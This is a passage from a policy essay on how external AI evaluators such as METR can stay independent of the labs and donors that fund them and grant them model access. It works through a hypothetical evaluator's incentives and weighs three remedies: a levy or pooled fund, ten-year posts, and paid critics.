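Anthropic announced narrower terms on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It can't veto their publications and may demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026). These terms are better than a right to remove anything confidential, but they apply to what METR has already written, and METR's earlier admission concerned claims and comparisons it had left out itself.

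### Three remedies for one evaluator

A hypothetical evaluator has 30 staff and a budget of $10 million a year. It gets $5 million from a large foundation, $1 million from governments and $4 million from donors who own $400 million of shares in one frontier lab. The foundation's grant and the donors' pledge both end on 30 June 2028. The lab also lets the evaluator study its unreleased models, and can end this access at any time.

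In early 2027 a researcher thinks of a $500,000 study of whether the lab's safeguards still work when other businesses build products on its models. The results would appear a few months before the renewal date. If the donors give 1 per cent of their holdings each year, and bad results lowered the share price by 1 per cent, their gift would fall by only $40,000. The researcher has more reason to worry about annoying the donors, because if bad results made them ten percentage points more likely to stop giving, the expected loss would be $400,000 a year. She might also worry about access and her own chances of working at the lab, and so never mention the idea.

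**A levy or pooled fund.** A government could make frontier labs pay a levy and have scientists outside the ministry distribute it, as the stronger levies on drug and gambling companies do. This would require a legislature's approval but not the labs' consent. Alternatively, the donors could give $12 million of shares to an independent fund, which would sell them at once and pay the evaluator $4 million a year for three years. During those years, the donors could not punish a bad result, and the share price would not affect the payments. If the fund also left the topic open, the researcher could propose her study without asking whether the donors would like it.

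The foundation's $5 million would still end in June 2028, and the lab would still control access. The fund's managers would also have to decide whether to renew the evaluator's funding, so the evaluator would have a reason to please them. If the foundation paid into the same fund, the evaluator would depend on one body for 90 per cent of its budget, which might be worse than its present position.

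Donors to a voluntary fund would have to agree to give up their choice of topics, and some may have to wait until they can sell their shares before giving. An evaluator with a rule like METR's would also have to decide whether to accept money from lab employees once they no longer control it.

**Long-term posts.** The foundation could pay for six of the 30 posts for ten years. At $250,000 a year each, this would cost $15 million, ignoring inflation and interest, and the foundation would have to pay it all at the start. The evaluator's managers would have to agree to dismiss these six people only for misconduct or poor work. If the researcher held one of the posts, she would keep her salary after June 2028 whatever she published.

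A ten-year salary would protect one researcher at an evaluator but not her 24 colleagues, and she might keep quiet for their sake. It also would not give her access to a lab's models or make her less interested in a job there. The evaluator could require people in these posts to wait two years after leaving before joining a company they had tested, but some good candidates would then refuse the posts. Long-term posts might do more for safety researchers inside the labs, because those who feared dismissal would have somewhere to go, though a new salary would not replace their unvested shares.

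**Paid criticism.** The evaluator could spend $200,000 a year, 2 per cent of its budget, on critics chosen by an outside panel. An open essay contest would probably attract complaints about the evaluator's statistics. It would be more useful for staff to keep a private log of studies they considered and unflattering claims they removed, and to let a critic read it. Suppose the lab accounted for a third of the evaluator's work but 12 of the 15 dropped studies in the log. One would expect about five, so the critic could ask why so many were dropped and publish the answer.

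The critic would not find an idea that the researcher had kept to herself. The researcher might be more willing to write the idea in the log if she knew that someone other than her manager would read it, but the donors and the lab would have as much power over the evaluator as before. The evaluator's managers would also have to accept the embarrassment, a funder would have to cover the cost, and the lab would have to let the critic see its confidential information in the log.

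None of these remedies gives the evaluator a right to study the lab's unreleased models. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. A lab could partly address this by promising access for three years and letting an outside arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. A legislature could go further and require access, but someone would have to recruit and keep inspectors who understand these systems.
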